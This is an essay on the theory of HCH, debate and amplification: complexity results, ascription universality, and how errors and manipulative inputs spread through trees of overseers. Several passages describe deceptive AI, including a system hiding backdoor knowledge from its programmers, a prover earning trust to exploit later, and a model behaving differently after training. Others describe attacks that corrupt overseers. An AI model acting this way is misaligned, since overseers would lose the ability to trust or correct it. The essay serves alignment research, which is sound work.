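Pointers remove the limit on the length of the tape. In Strong HCH, a copy can receive the machine's state, the symbol under its head, and pointers to everything on the left and everything on the right. To move the head one square to the right, she opens the right-hand pointer and finds the next symbol and a pointer to the rest. She then adds the symbol she is leaving to the front of the left-hand list. Each move takes her no longer on a tape of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ squares than on a tape of ten.

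Hubinger concludes that Strong HCH accesses R, the class of all problems for which some program always halts with the right answer. No computer can solve a problem outside R. But the result requires unlimited storage, and on a large enough tape even a pointer's address would be too long for any physical machine to hold.

Debate can also go beyond PSPACE. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives NEXP as the class for debate with cross-examination. In this version, a debater can question copies of her opponent who don't see one another's answers, so the opponent has to keep to one consistent story. NEXP contains the problems where proving a yes answer may take an exponentially long proof that a computer can check in exponential time.

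| Arrangement | Class | What a computer would need to solve these problems |
|---|---|---|
| H alone | P | Polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with any amount of time |
| Weak HCH | EXP | Exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Exponential time to check a proof that someone supplies |
| Strong HCH | R | Any finite amount of time and memory |

Each class contains the one above it, though nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P.

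### More than one behaviour can fit the definition

In Hubinger's proofs, every chain of questions from the original problem ends at one that H can answer unaided. If H's questions can go on forever, the definition of HCH may not pick out a single behaviour. Suppose that H always asks the machine M the question she was given and repeats its reply:

H(q, M) = M(q).  
"M always answers yes" fits the definition, and so does "M always answers no".

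Both answers fit because this H repeats M's answer. If she always gave the opposite answer, no fixed answer would fit, and M's answer would have to be random, with yes and no equally likely.

Some solutions could be harmful. Cousin_it also asked Christiano about a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into giving the same answer. A machine that always gave this answer would satisfy the definition of HCH. Christiano agreed that H alone doesn't determine HCH when chains of questions can go on forever. He replied that if there is a bad solution, someone has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one on its own.

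With a finite budget, the tree has only one possible behaviour. A copy with no budget left can't consult anyone, so her answers depend only on H and the question. Her answers determine those of the copies who can consult only her level, and so on up to the top. In the first example, the last copy in the chain has to answer by herself and everyone above her repeats her answer, so the result is no better than H's unaided guess. A universal answer could still appear, but some copy would have to write it or find it in her input. In the unlimited version, it can satisfy the definition without anyone having thought of it.

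### HCH as a bounded reflective oracle

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, models HCH with a reflective oracle, a mathematical tool made for this kind of self-reference. The oracle answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the same oracle, and it avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Demski thinks this model of HCH is too powerful because the oracle could report the result of any computation, however large.

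He instead uses a bounded reflective oracle, which limits how long each program can run and how many further calls it can lead to. HCH is then a program that simulates H with access to this oracle, where H only asks about further simulations of herself. The translation also works in the other direction, since H can carry out any such program's steps by hand and pass its oracle calls to other copies.

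This lets Demski compare HCH with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Logical induction works like a betting market in which the traders are programs, the prices are the probabilities, and traders who bet well gain influence. In Demski's version, each trader is a strategy for answering questions with the oracle's help. Traders can also consult the market itself, so on any given day the market produces its answers with access to its own answers, much as HCH does. Unlike HCH, which is built from one person at one moment, the market also learns from feedback and can give better answers later. Demski describes HCH as a freeze-frame of this longer process.

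HCH lacks the guarantees that come with this learning, such as a limit on how far anyone can exploit a logical inductor's beliefs. Nothing in the definition of HCH prevents one copy of H from giving a claim a probability of 70% while another copy, who received the opposite claim, gives it 60%. Someone could then sell H a $1 bet on each claim at those prices, collecting $1.30 and paying out only $1. A logical inductor may make mistakes like this for a while, but no efficient trader can profit from them without limit.

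A logical inductor also provably trusts its future opinions more than its present ones. No similar theorem shows that H should trust a larger HCH tree more than a smaller one. Demski suggests that an assumption about H might give a similar result, for instance that as she deliberates, she eventually notices and corrects any set of bets that is certain to lose money and that an efficient program could find. But HCH needs much less information about H, since it uses only her answers. Demski doesn't know how to define an improved version of a particular person within logical induction.

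### From the proofs to people and training

Hubinger's proofs start with a Turing machine that already solves the problem and give H a strategy for running it. They show that she can divide any computation into small steps if she knows what the computation is. Nobody knows a program for the $100,000 investment question, so H can't use the proofs to decide what to ask first. The proofs are therefore much better evidence that the tree can carry out a method than that it can find one.

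Running time is also a poor description of a person's limits. A commenter under Hubinger's post pointed out that people can solve some very small cases of logic problems that are hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as analogies only, and the judges in those results never make mistakes. They infer that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' abilities would be the main practical limit. Experiments are needed to find out whether people are above that threshold.

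Some later models don't require H to be a program. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgment as an oracle that answers yes or no, and studies debates that consult it only a few times. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, two debaters can use a constant number of human judgments to settle any computation that people could judge correctly. The honest debater needs only limited computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

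Debate suits this approach because its PSPACE proof treats the judge as a black box. Another well-known proof shows that a single AI system could convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any PSPACE problem, but it rewrites the judge's procedure as algebra, which nobody can do when the judge is a person. Modeling H as an oracle still assumes that H never gets tired or answers the same question in two different ways.

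Training is a separate problem, because all these proofs assume perfect play or a perfectly trained model. Irving and colleagues describe how two debaters might both learn to be honest and so stop practising how to expose lies, after which one starts lying again and wins for a while. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes good human input and "exploration guarantees" among the things debate still needs. The guarantees would give developers reason to believe that training had tried enough strategies to find the good ones. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, AISI seeks formal guarantees for methods of supervising stronger systems and proofs of what those methods can't do.

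Another commenter under Hubinger's post objected that if nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P, then nobody can build the perfectly trained models in these proofs, and arguments about those models don't establish that real ones are safe. Hubinger agreed with the main point, but replied that researchers need guarantees that also hold when training is imperfect. The commenter who had raised the trillion numbers defended the theorems as a useful check, comparing them to proofs that a learning algorithm would succeed with unlimited data and computing power. That defence seems fair, because a design that failed even with a tireless H and perfect training would be a poor place to start. But passing the check is only weak evidence that a trained model would work.

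## Whether the tree knows all that a simpler system knows

A tree can run a program step by step without learning the information the program contains. Suppose H uses her tree to supervise a model that writes stories, and the model copies a chapter from one of the thousands of books in its training data. The copies of H could recompute every number inside the model using the method in Hubinger's proofs. If none of them learns that the chapter comes from that book, the tree will still rate it highly, and training will push the model to copy more.

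Christiano thinks that whether amplification is aligned depends largely on whether HCH can avoid this failure, because a model can mislead any overseer who lacks information the model has. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he looks for an overseer that is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation. He calls this property "ascription universality", and chose the awkward name partly to save better names for better definitions.

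### What a program believes

To compare an overseer with a program, Christiano first needs a way to say what each believes. For a question-answering system A, such as the tree, he asks it. If A replies to "are there infinitely many twin primes?" with "probably, though it's hard to be sure", he counts that as A's belief. This would not work for a system that lies or only understands Spanish. But a person who relies on the tree can only use what it tells her, so he counts only the overseer's answers as its beliefs.

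The supervised computation, C, may not answer questions at all. Christiano therefore accepts any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from what it does, and he gives several examples:

- Someone could assume that a chess program is trying to win, and infer from its moves that it values a pawn at three tempi (turns gained or lost).
- Someone could ask what the output depends on. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number were composite, then the program "knows" that 113,327 is prime.
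- Someone could look at one part of a program by itself. A part that arranges data in memory may have beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data.

A program that outputs 1 for every number should not be credited with knowing that 113,327 is prime, because it would output 1 whether or not the number was prime. Anyone who credited it with this knowledge would have to work out that the number is prime herself. Christiano's informal test is that ascribing knowledge to a system is unreasonable if making the ascription requires doing the hard work. He has no exact definition of "reasonable" and considers this the least formal part of the proposal.

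One program can have several sets of beliefs under this approach. The chess program might be trying to win or to play like a human, and each assumption leads to different beliefs. The overseer has to match all of these sets, and Christiano expects the crazier ones to be easier to match.

### When one set of beliefs dominates another

A better-informed overseer can't be more accurate than C on every single question. C will sometimes guess and be right, and even someone who learns a true fact will usually change her mind in the wrong direction about something. Christiano instead asks which of the two a particular observer would trust. The overseer dominates C, from that observer's point of view, if

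𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The symbols mean the following:

- X is anything the observer might want to estimate, as long as it has an upper and a lower limit. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
- 𝔼 stands for the observer's expectations, so 𝔼[X] is her best estimate of X. For a yes-or-no question, it is her probability of yes.
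- 𝔼¹ stands for the overseer's expectations, and 𝔼² for those that someone has ascribed to C.
- Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is a piece of information about both, such as "𝔼¹[X] is below 0.2 and 𝔼²[X] is above 0.8".
- The vertical bar means "given".

The left side is the observer's estimate of X after she learns Φ. The right side is what she then expects the overseer's estimate to be. If the two sides are equal for every X and every Φ, she adopts the overseer's estimate whatever she learns about C.

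Christiano uses "nice" to mean roughly that Φ is simple to define and open, in the mathematical sense. When an open property holds, it can be confirmed from a finite number of estimates, even if each is known only approximately. For example, being above 0.8 is an open property, but being exactly 0.8 is not. Φ needs some restriction like this to avoid paradoxes when X depends on the overseer's own answers. Christiano isn't sure the formula is exactly right, though he thinks it is at least roughly what he wants.

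His example of what the definition would achieve is a computer with a hidden backdoor, which lets an attacker take control of the machine. For instance, suppose C designs 100 computers and builds a backdoor into ten of them. H picks one, knowing that ten have backdoors but not which ones. Let X be 1 if the computer she picks has a backdoor.

If the tree can't find any of the backdoors, its best answer is 0.1 for every machine. H agrees with this answer as long as she hears nothing about C, so both sides of the equation are 0.1. But if she learns that C's probability for this machine is above 0.8, she raises her estimate to 1, because C designed it. The tree's answer is still 0.1, so the equation fails. The tree's answers are well calibrated, since one machine in ten has a backdoor, but C has information that the tree lacks. To dominate C, the tree has to find the ten backdoors.

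Now suppose another program only guesses which machines have backdoors. Its guesses give H no reason to change her estimate, so a tree that answers 0.1 every time may still dominate the program.

Christiano also considers a C that exploits a predictable flaw in the tree's reasoning, such as too much optimism about some kind of activity. A universal tree would know about the flaw too. He argues that if it kept reasoning the same way, it would in some sense be endorsing that reasoning.

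H can also use the equation to work out when to rely on the tree's rewards. Let U(a) be how good an action a is, and suppose the model's reward is the tree's estimate of this, 𝔼¹[U(a)]. If the model chooses a₁ over a₂ because a₁ earns a higher reward, then the tree's estimate of U(a₁) − U(a₂) is positive. H can take X to be this difference and Φ to be the fact that the tree's estimate of it is positive. The right side of the equation is then positive, so the left side is too, which means H also expects a₁ to be the better action. Learning what C believes would not reverse this. The argument assumes that the model always chooses what the tree would reward, so it doesn't cover a model that behaves well in training and differently afterwards.

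Domination is a claim about what the observer expects, so it can't rule out bad luck. C might act on an assumption that the tree considers silly and turn out to be right. Someone who searches through a very large number of programs may well find one that gets lucky in this way. Christiano responds by treating the whole search as the computation the overseer must dominate. He also argues that the subjective standard is good enough, because people worry about AI safety when they expect something bad to happen, and domination would remove this reason to expect it.

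### How much larger the overseer may be

No single overseer can dominate every computation, since someone can always write a more sophisticated program. Christiano therefore assigns each computation C its own overseer, A[C], with resources that grow with the complexity of C. This family of overseers is universal if each A[C] dominates its C.

He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. For HCH, he hopes that a tree with some helpful advice and a budget of kn will dominate a tree with no advice and a budget of n, where k is a constant greater than 1. If k is 3 and C uses a billion operations, the overseer needs three billion. If the overseer needed n² operations instead, it would use a billion billion, which is a billion times as many as C uses.

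Christiano distinguishes an idealised case from a practical one. In the idealised case, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and the overseer is given a perfect optimiser. One of his designs uses HCH to compute two functions. Info scores how much a piece of advice would help with a question, and Answer uses the advice to reply to the question. The optimiser finds the highest-scoring advice of about the same length as a description of C, and the overseer uses it. For the question about the backdoors, this advice might be a list of the ten machines and where to look in each. His other candidates are Max-HCH and debate between perfect debaters.

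In the practical case, the optimisation is limited and the overseer can use C as a hint. Copies of H might trace a neural network's behaviour back to individual training examples and inspect the network with interpretability tools, which are meant to reveal what the numbers inside it represent. Debaters might train alongside the network and share its weights.

Christiano expects a practical design to be universal only if its idealised version is. He thinks none of his practical suggestions is plausibly universal without some additional mechanism. Even in the idealised case, he would restrict H to inputs she can handle sensibly.

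### Programs that are hard to dominate

Christiano tests the definition on programs like those machine learning produces. C searches for a simpler program, f, that correctly answers questions with known answers, then uses f on new questions. H has reason to trust f because it has worked so far, even if nobody understands it. The tree therefore can't ignore f's methods. If an image classifier has learned that pictures of dogs usually contain a certain curve, the tree has to know when a new picture contains that curve.

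HCH has the best chance of matching f's knowledge when f reasons in sentences. Suppose f predicts poker games from the rules of poker and the axiom that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The tree can follow f's deductions and check how well the axiom fits past games. If the tree starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the axiom, and each of twenty hands is twice as likely if the axiom is true as if it is false, the odds become about 1,049 to 1 in favour (2²⁰ / 1,000). The tree can then use the axiom to draw every conclusion that f draws.

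Physical modelling is harder. Here f simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. A reasonable ascription might credit C with many beliefs about Alice and Bob, although f only keeps track of atoms. The tree can check that f's physics predicts well, but it also needs a "bridging hypothesis" about which atoms make up Alice and what their movements mean. Christiano suggests searching for bridging hypotheses and keeping those that explain other things the tree knows about the room. He hopes this won't be much harder than finding the physics, because physics that explains so many high-level facts must already contain part of the connection between atoms and those facts.

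In his example of alien reasoning, the program f forecasts the stock market by filling in a table. Each proposition has a row and a column with the same number, and each entry is the probability that the row's proposition and the column's proposition are both true. The program fills in the entries it already has, then chooses the rest to make the determinant, a number calculated from the whole table, as large as possible.

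A small version has three propositions: a fact the program already knows, "the market will rise today" and "the central bank will cut interest rates today". The program also has a rule that a cut always makes the market rise. Let r be the probability of a rise and c the probability of a cut. The probability of both is also c, and the determinant works out to (1 − r)(r − c)c. These three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3. This gives c = 1/3 and r = 2/3:

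| | Known fact | Market rises | Bank cuts rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Market rises | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Bank cuts rates | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The program outputs 2/3 as its forecast for the market. While computing this, it also assigns a probability of 1/3 to a rate cut, although nobody asked for that estimate. Someone could reasonably ascribe that belief to C.

The real program's table has no labels. From its record, the tree can easily learn that the number it outputs is a good forecast. To learn anything about interest rates, the tree has to discover what the other rows stand for. It might do this by comparing two explanations of the program's success:

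- The program follows certain rules about its table, picks the largest determinant, and happens to forecast well.
- With these labels, the world itself tends to match tables with large determinants.

The explanation with labels accounts for both why the program's rules agree with facts the tree already knows and why its forecasts succeed. Christiano hopes that a careful Bayesian (someone who weighs explanations by their prior plausibility and fit with the evidence) would favour the labels exactly when H would accept them on reflection. He calls the discussion "pretty speculative" and says he has no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning that applies to this setting.

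There may be a mathematical argument for why the table method works, but Christiano doesn't want the tree to depend on finding it. The argument might be much longer than the method and harder to find, and other successful methods may have no understandable argument behind them. Without such an argument, the tree has to search for labels, and that search could be enormous. A table with twenty rows and a hundred possible meanings for each row has up to 10⁴⁰ labellings. With perfect optimisation, the size of the search doesn't matter, but a practical tree would need a good way to narrow it down.

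People also trust some programs that have no track record. For example, an automated mathematician deserves trust from the first day if all its proofs pass a proof checker. Christiano's last case is a process f that designs a new reasoning process g, where H trusts g only because f had good reason to expect it to work. If the tree already dominates f, it knows those reasons. Dominating g is then the same problem, except that the tree starts out knowing what f knows. This is a good argument that understanding can pass along a chain of designers, but it assumes the tree dominates f, which may be as opaque as the table program. Christiano is tentatively optimistic about agents that design other agents, but "much more worried" about opaque computations that simply work.

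### Whose knowledge sets the standard

The definition depends heavily on what the observer knows. If H has just thought of a random number, she will trust herself about it more than she trusts the tree, so the equation fails. For the tree to be universal from her point of view, it has to know every fact she knows.

One reader suggested a weaker requirement: once H knows the tree's estimate of X, further information about the tree and C should not change her own estimate, so 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]. A reply in the same thread gave a counterexample, illustrated here with two of the computers. The tree and C both know that machine 0 has a backdoor and machine 1 does not. H doesn't know this. She has secretly chosen machine 0, and X is whether her chosen machine has a backdoor. The tree doesn't know which machine she chose, so it answers 0.5. If H learns that C is sure machine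 0 has a backdoor, her estimate rises to 1. The weaker requirement therefore fails too, even though C knows nothing that the tree doesn't.

HCH has an advantage here because every copy knows what H knows. But other people know different things. Christiano says that a debate he judges himself may be universal from his own point of view, while a debate judged by Alice can't be unless he believes she knows everything he knows. Similarly, engineers at Google might conclude that their system serves its users well, and a user with different beliefs might disagree. Christiano compares this to any other product a company builds. He would prefer a definition based on justified belief, which would not depend on an observer, but philosophers have worked on that for a long time and he doesn't see how to approach it.

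The problem gets worse if H may only see short, simple inputs. This limit removes any knowledge she can only use on larger inputs, so the restricted tree fails the test from her full point of view and can pass only from the point of view of someone who knows less. A reader asked why anyone should trust that less informed point of view. Christiano replied that you should be "pretty happy" if he convinced you that, without much knowledge of chemistry, you would expect good results from an AI. The AI might cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but he thinks that overall you should not expect a safety problem. He agreed that relying on a less informed point of view was a sign of a deficient definition, and he expected to replace the definition before anyone built a system that relied on it. I think the reader's objection stands, because the reply doesn't explain how H could tell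 which missing knowledge is harmless.

Another commenter objected to inferring beliefs from behaviour at all. He had argued elsewhere that nobody can, in general, work out what an agent wants from what it does, because a strange action may reflect a strange goal or a mistake. Beliefs have the same problem, so whoever interprets the program partly decides what it believes. In the same discussion, Christiano said that he doesn't assume there is any fact about what a system really believes. He is willing to let someone say that an addition program has beliefs about which operations please God, because arbitrary beliefs like these are no harder for the tree to dominate. This answers part of the objection, since nobody has to find the one correct interpretation, but the definition still has to specify which interpretations are reasonable.

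Evan Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality* describes a case that could get past that boundary. Suppose a deceptive system knows about the backdoors and tells its programmers that every computer is safe. Someone who examined its reasoning could find the knowledge it was hiding. But if the system were replaced with a lookup table of the same false answers, an examiner looking only for beliefs inside the table would find nothing hidden, because the table does no reasoning. Hubinger thinks distillation could produce something like this if a powerful amplified system fills a simpler model with unsafe answers. The definition can cover the case by including the beliefs of every system that helped create the table. In practice, though, even perfect tools for inspecting the finished model might not be enough unless people could also inspect the training process.

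Hubinger's summary also states the property differently, calling a system universal if its stated beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. Christiano commented that this is probably the better approach in the long run, and that within OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving was calling a similar property "belief closure".

Nobody has proved that an HCH made of people is universal. A proof would need to specify exactly which ascriptions are reasonable and how H answers questions, and later restatements of the definition specify neither. The theorems that treat human judgment as an oracle don't prove universality either, because they don't guarantee that a debate would reveal everything C knows.

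### Could HCH match Ramanujan?

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu asks whether HCH could dominate an AI theorem prover that reasons as the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan did. A universal HCH would have to. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and later mathematicians have proved almost all of them. He was famous for answers that seemed to come from nowhere, and he credited his ability to his family goddess. Zhu accepts that people can check such results by reasoning in explicit steps, but he sees no reason why explicit steps should reproduce the intuitions behind them. As far as he knows, no mathematician since has reasoned in Ramanujan's style.

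One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains a further fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of such problems. He explained that he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to mind.

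In the comments on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a reader argued that this is less mysterious than it sounds. The totals are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2, which rearranges to

(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1.

This is a form of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions. The only solution in the range is n = 288 and x = 204, where the numbers on each side add up to 20,706. The commenter thought that an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation within a minute and would think of continued fractions almost instantly.

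The same reader cited Bruce Berndt, who has proved each of the 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before he went to Cambridge. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked everything out step by step. Even the famous remark that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways was already in a notebook. The reader concluded that anyone who could imitate today's best mathematicians could imitate Ramanujan.

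This weakens Zhu's example more than his objection, since he has the same doubt about every mathematician since Ramanujan. The algebra of the street puzzle takes two or three lines, and any careful copy of H could check it. The skill is in thinking of Pell's equation, which takes long experience with such problems. Copies of an H who had never heard of the equation would have to rediscover it or find another method.

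In a later discussion with the researcher Wei Dai, Christiano said that a universal tree may rely on an intuition simply because it works. If the prover has been right every time someone could check it, the tree can conclude that the prover makes true statements and believe it about a new theorem. But the same record fits equally well with the hypothesis that the prover makes true statements only when someone can check them. Dai worried that this hypothesis could keep a probability of almost 50%, which would be unsafe in a scheme that has to rely on such judgments many times. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, since the record can't favour either hypothesis and their probabilities depend on how plausible each was to begin with. He added that the bad hypothesis is catastrophic only if the prover has a goal of its own and tells the truth to earn trust that it means to exploit later.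 To dominate such a prover, the tree would have to know about that goal, which the prover's past theorems wouldn't reveal.

Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover. He saw no reason to expect a budget of kn to be enough, because the tree might first have to develop new theories about why the prover's methods work. The budget needed could grow faster than any fixed power of n. He also wondered whether an overseer who understood everything in a model would in effect be programming it by hand, and whether there would then be faster ways to do that than training. Christiano replied that the overseer only needs to know the facts that the model knows, not to understand everything it does. He thinks linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, yet running it is much easier than choosing the line by hand.

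Another commenter replied to Dai with a less demanding rule for the narrower job of screening out dangerous computations: the tree rejects anything it can't understand within its budget. This rule would make H safer, but she would lose the theorems of a prover like Ramanujan whenever the tree took too long to understand how the prover found them.

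## How errors and manipulative inputs spread, and what limits them

In the multiplication tree, one swapped pair of digits made the product wrong. If H makes such a slip once in a hundred times, another copy given the same numbers will probably get them right, so asking several copies helps protect against these errors. It doesn't help against an input that makes every copy fail. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Nine other copies of him could probably contain the one who has the urge. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the group, it would persuade all ten copies if they saw it. He calls an input like this an attack.

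### Voting against random errors

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and H gets each step wrong 1% of the time. The chance that every step succeeds is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one run in 23,000. Now let three copies do each step independently, and keep the answer that at least two of them give. A step fails only if two or three copies err:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298.

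The chance that all 1,000 steps succeed is then 0.999702¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74, but the process takes three times as much work. If nine copies do each step, voting in three groups of three and then between the groups, the chance rises to about 0.9997.

These figures depend on the copies making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that one step in a thousand is so confusing that every copy gets it wrong. H's overall error rate is still 1%, but a tenth of her errors are now shared, and no number of votes can remove them.

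| Copies per step | All errors independent | A tenth of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.00004 |
| 9 | 0.9997 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |

Copies of one person are likely to share many errors, since they have the same education and the same blind spots. Saving H's choices for reuse makes this worse, because three votes that come from one saved choice amount to one vote. Voting also makes a wrong answer more likely on questions that most copies get wrong. If each copy independently has a 90% chance of error, a majority of three is wrong 97% of the time.

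### Voting when there are many good answers

A majority vote also needs matching answers. Three copies who multiply 3 by 5019 should all say 15,057, but three copies asked how to invest $100,000 will write three different plans. Christiano describes an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, nothing can bring the failure rate below 1%.

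His proposal, which he calls reliability amplification, has three copies talk for a while and each suggest an action. Each copy then approves as many of the suggestions as she likes, and a program chooses at random among those with the most approvals. He assumes that, on every input, each copy has, say, a 99% chance of being well-meaning and is otherwise hostile. Two hostile copies in a group of three will probably win, but only about three groups in 10,000 have two. About 3% of groups have one hostile copy. If the program picked one of the three suggestions at random, it would pick hers a third of the time, and the failure rate would be back at 1%. So the method helps only if the two well-meaning copies can spot a bad suggestion more often than chance.

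Limiting failures gets harder when the copies have to act more than once. Each copy may have her own long-term plan, so choosing one copy's first step commits the group to a plan that only she knows and that the others can't continue if she fails later. Christiano therefore needs the copies to build a shared plan that any of them could continue. He also needs them to be about equally able, because a hostile copy who is much cleverer than the other two can make failures more likely in ways they don't notice, even if they never adopt her suggestion.

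Adam Kalai's *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a related way of combining AI models, which assumes that more than half of them are safe. It draws answers from the overlap between the models' likely outputs and abstains if there is no overlap. In a tree of copies, abstaining would be better than sabotage, but a copy waiting for that answer would have to find another way to finish her step.

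Voting also takes time that the copies could have spent on the problem, so it makes the tree more reliable but less able. Amplification has the opposite effect. Christiano supposes that a round of amplification adds Δ′ to the agent's ability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a round of voting subtracts Δ from its ability and divides its failure rate by R. Alternating them can improve both if

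Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, suppose amplification adds three units of ability and makes failure ten times as likely, while voting removes one unit and makes failure a hundred times less likely. Two rounds of amplification and one of voting then add five units of ability and leave the failure rate unchanged. If amplification instead added only one unit and made failure a thousand times as likely, while voting removed one unit and made failure ten times less likely, each round of amplification would need three rounds of voting to offset the added failures, and the agent would lose two units overall. Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing". Testing it would require measuring these quantities for a tree of people, which nobody has done.

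### Splitting up a harmful message

Christiano measures an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly. Security amplification means arranging copies of an agent so that an attack on the group is harder to find than an attack on one copy. He wants each round of amplification to multiply the difficulty. If every round doubled it, twenty rounds would make an attack about a million times harder to find. The copies have to achieve this without knowing their own weaknesses, because the attacker may be smarter than they are.

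His candidate for this is meta-execution. Suppose H malfunctions whenever she reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". A copy who receives a sentence containing it sees only "the sentence with list of words [x]". Three other copies each open one word and can answer questions about it. Further copies combine the answers into a meaning, such as "the assertion that [x] does not have property [y]". The tree could then respond to the sentence without any copy having read it.

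Christiano makes the example harder by supposing that H also malfunctions if she merely thinks of the phrase. A copy who has seen "not playing so…" might guess the rest. He proposes that the copies vary their wording and methods at random, so that an attacker can't steer any of them to one unusual phrase. Some copy may still come across it by accident in a long computation, but this won't happen to most copies at once, so voting can handle those cases.

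Splitting sentences into words doesn't protect against a bad argument that persuades anyone who understands it. To guard against such arguments, the copies also have to split up the judging, by answering questions like "Does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" and then reviewing the list of steps that led them to agree. A wrong argument could still get through if it looked convincing at every level of review. Christiano found it hard to construct a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much review should count as wrong. His difficulty is weak evidence that no such argument exists, because the attackers he is worried about are better at constructing arguments than he is.

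He also suggested testing whether a person working through meta-execution can make decisions without ever encountering some chosen simple idea, even when someone else picks the inputs to expose her to it. After a summer of trying meta-execution in a programming project, he was more hopeful about such claims. But he later added that meta-execution clearly can't amplify security on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

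### Which questions are simple enough to be safe

The argument for security amplification holds only if questions below some level of complexity are safe for H to read and every question above that level can be split into simpler ones. No copy would then need to read anything complex enough to contain an attack.

To define complexity, Christiano imagines asking H to make up a question at random by some method that isn't malicious. If µ(Q) is the probability that she comes up with Q, the complexity of Q is

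k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that she would produce once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits. Half of the time, her method is to think of another random question and take one of its subquestions. This is why splitting tends to simplify. "When did [a] happen?" could come from "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", from "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?", or from many other questions. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are these parent questions, and each has N subquestions, the probability of the subquestion Q′ is at least

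(µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

Suppose N is 16 and there are 64 equally likely parents. Q′ is then at least 64/32 = 2 times as likely as any one parent, so it is simpler by at least one bit. With only ten parents, the formula would not guarantee that Q′ is simpler. A subquestion therefore has to leave out enough of its parent that the parent is hard to guess. Christiano said there was no way this was the right definition of complexity, and hoped for a better one.

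People could partly test whether simple questions are safe. A tester who tries one question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten testers would need fifty years to try 100 million. Christiano suspected that testers who deliberately looked for weak spots would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random search, which would shorten the fifty years to between about 18 days and five years. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. Even at a thousand times the speed of random search, ten testers would need about 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover 10³⁰ questions, so H's safety at anything near that scale would have to rest on some argument other than testing.

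### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight

These limits describe an H very different from the one who has fifteen minutes and reads whatever she likes. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), the researcher William Saunders gave the two versions names. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and can read as much of the input and of the replies to her subquestions as she has time for. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a fixed, finite set, and has to pass everything else along unopened. Saunders worked out how much she could read at once if the set had 10⁸ or 10³⁰ members:

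| Kind of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale pixels in 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

She is restricted so severely because an attack can spread. A corrupted high-bandwidth copy can write the harmful argument into her reply. Her parent reads it, becomes corrupted and includes it in the questions she sends to everyone else. A larger tree also has more copies who might start this. If copies can read only messages that someone has already checked, a corrupted copy cannot show the argument to another.

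Because the set of inputs is finite, H could also, in principle, answer each one in advance, and a table of her responses could then replace her. Saunders concluded that anyone who thinks a tree of lookup tables couldn't do a task should also think that a low-bandwidth H couldn't do it.

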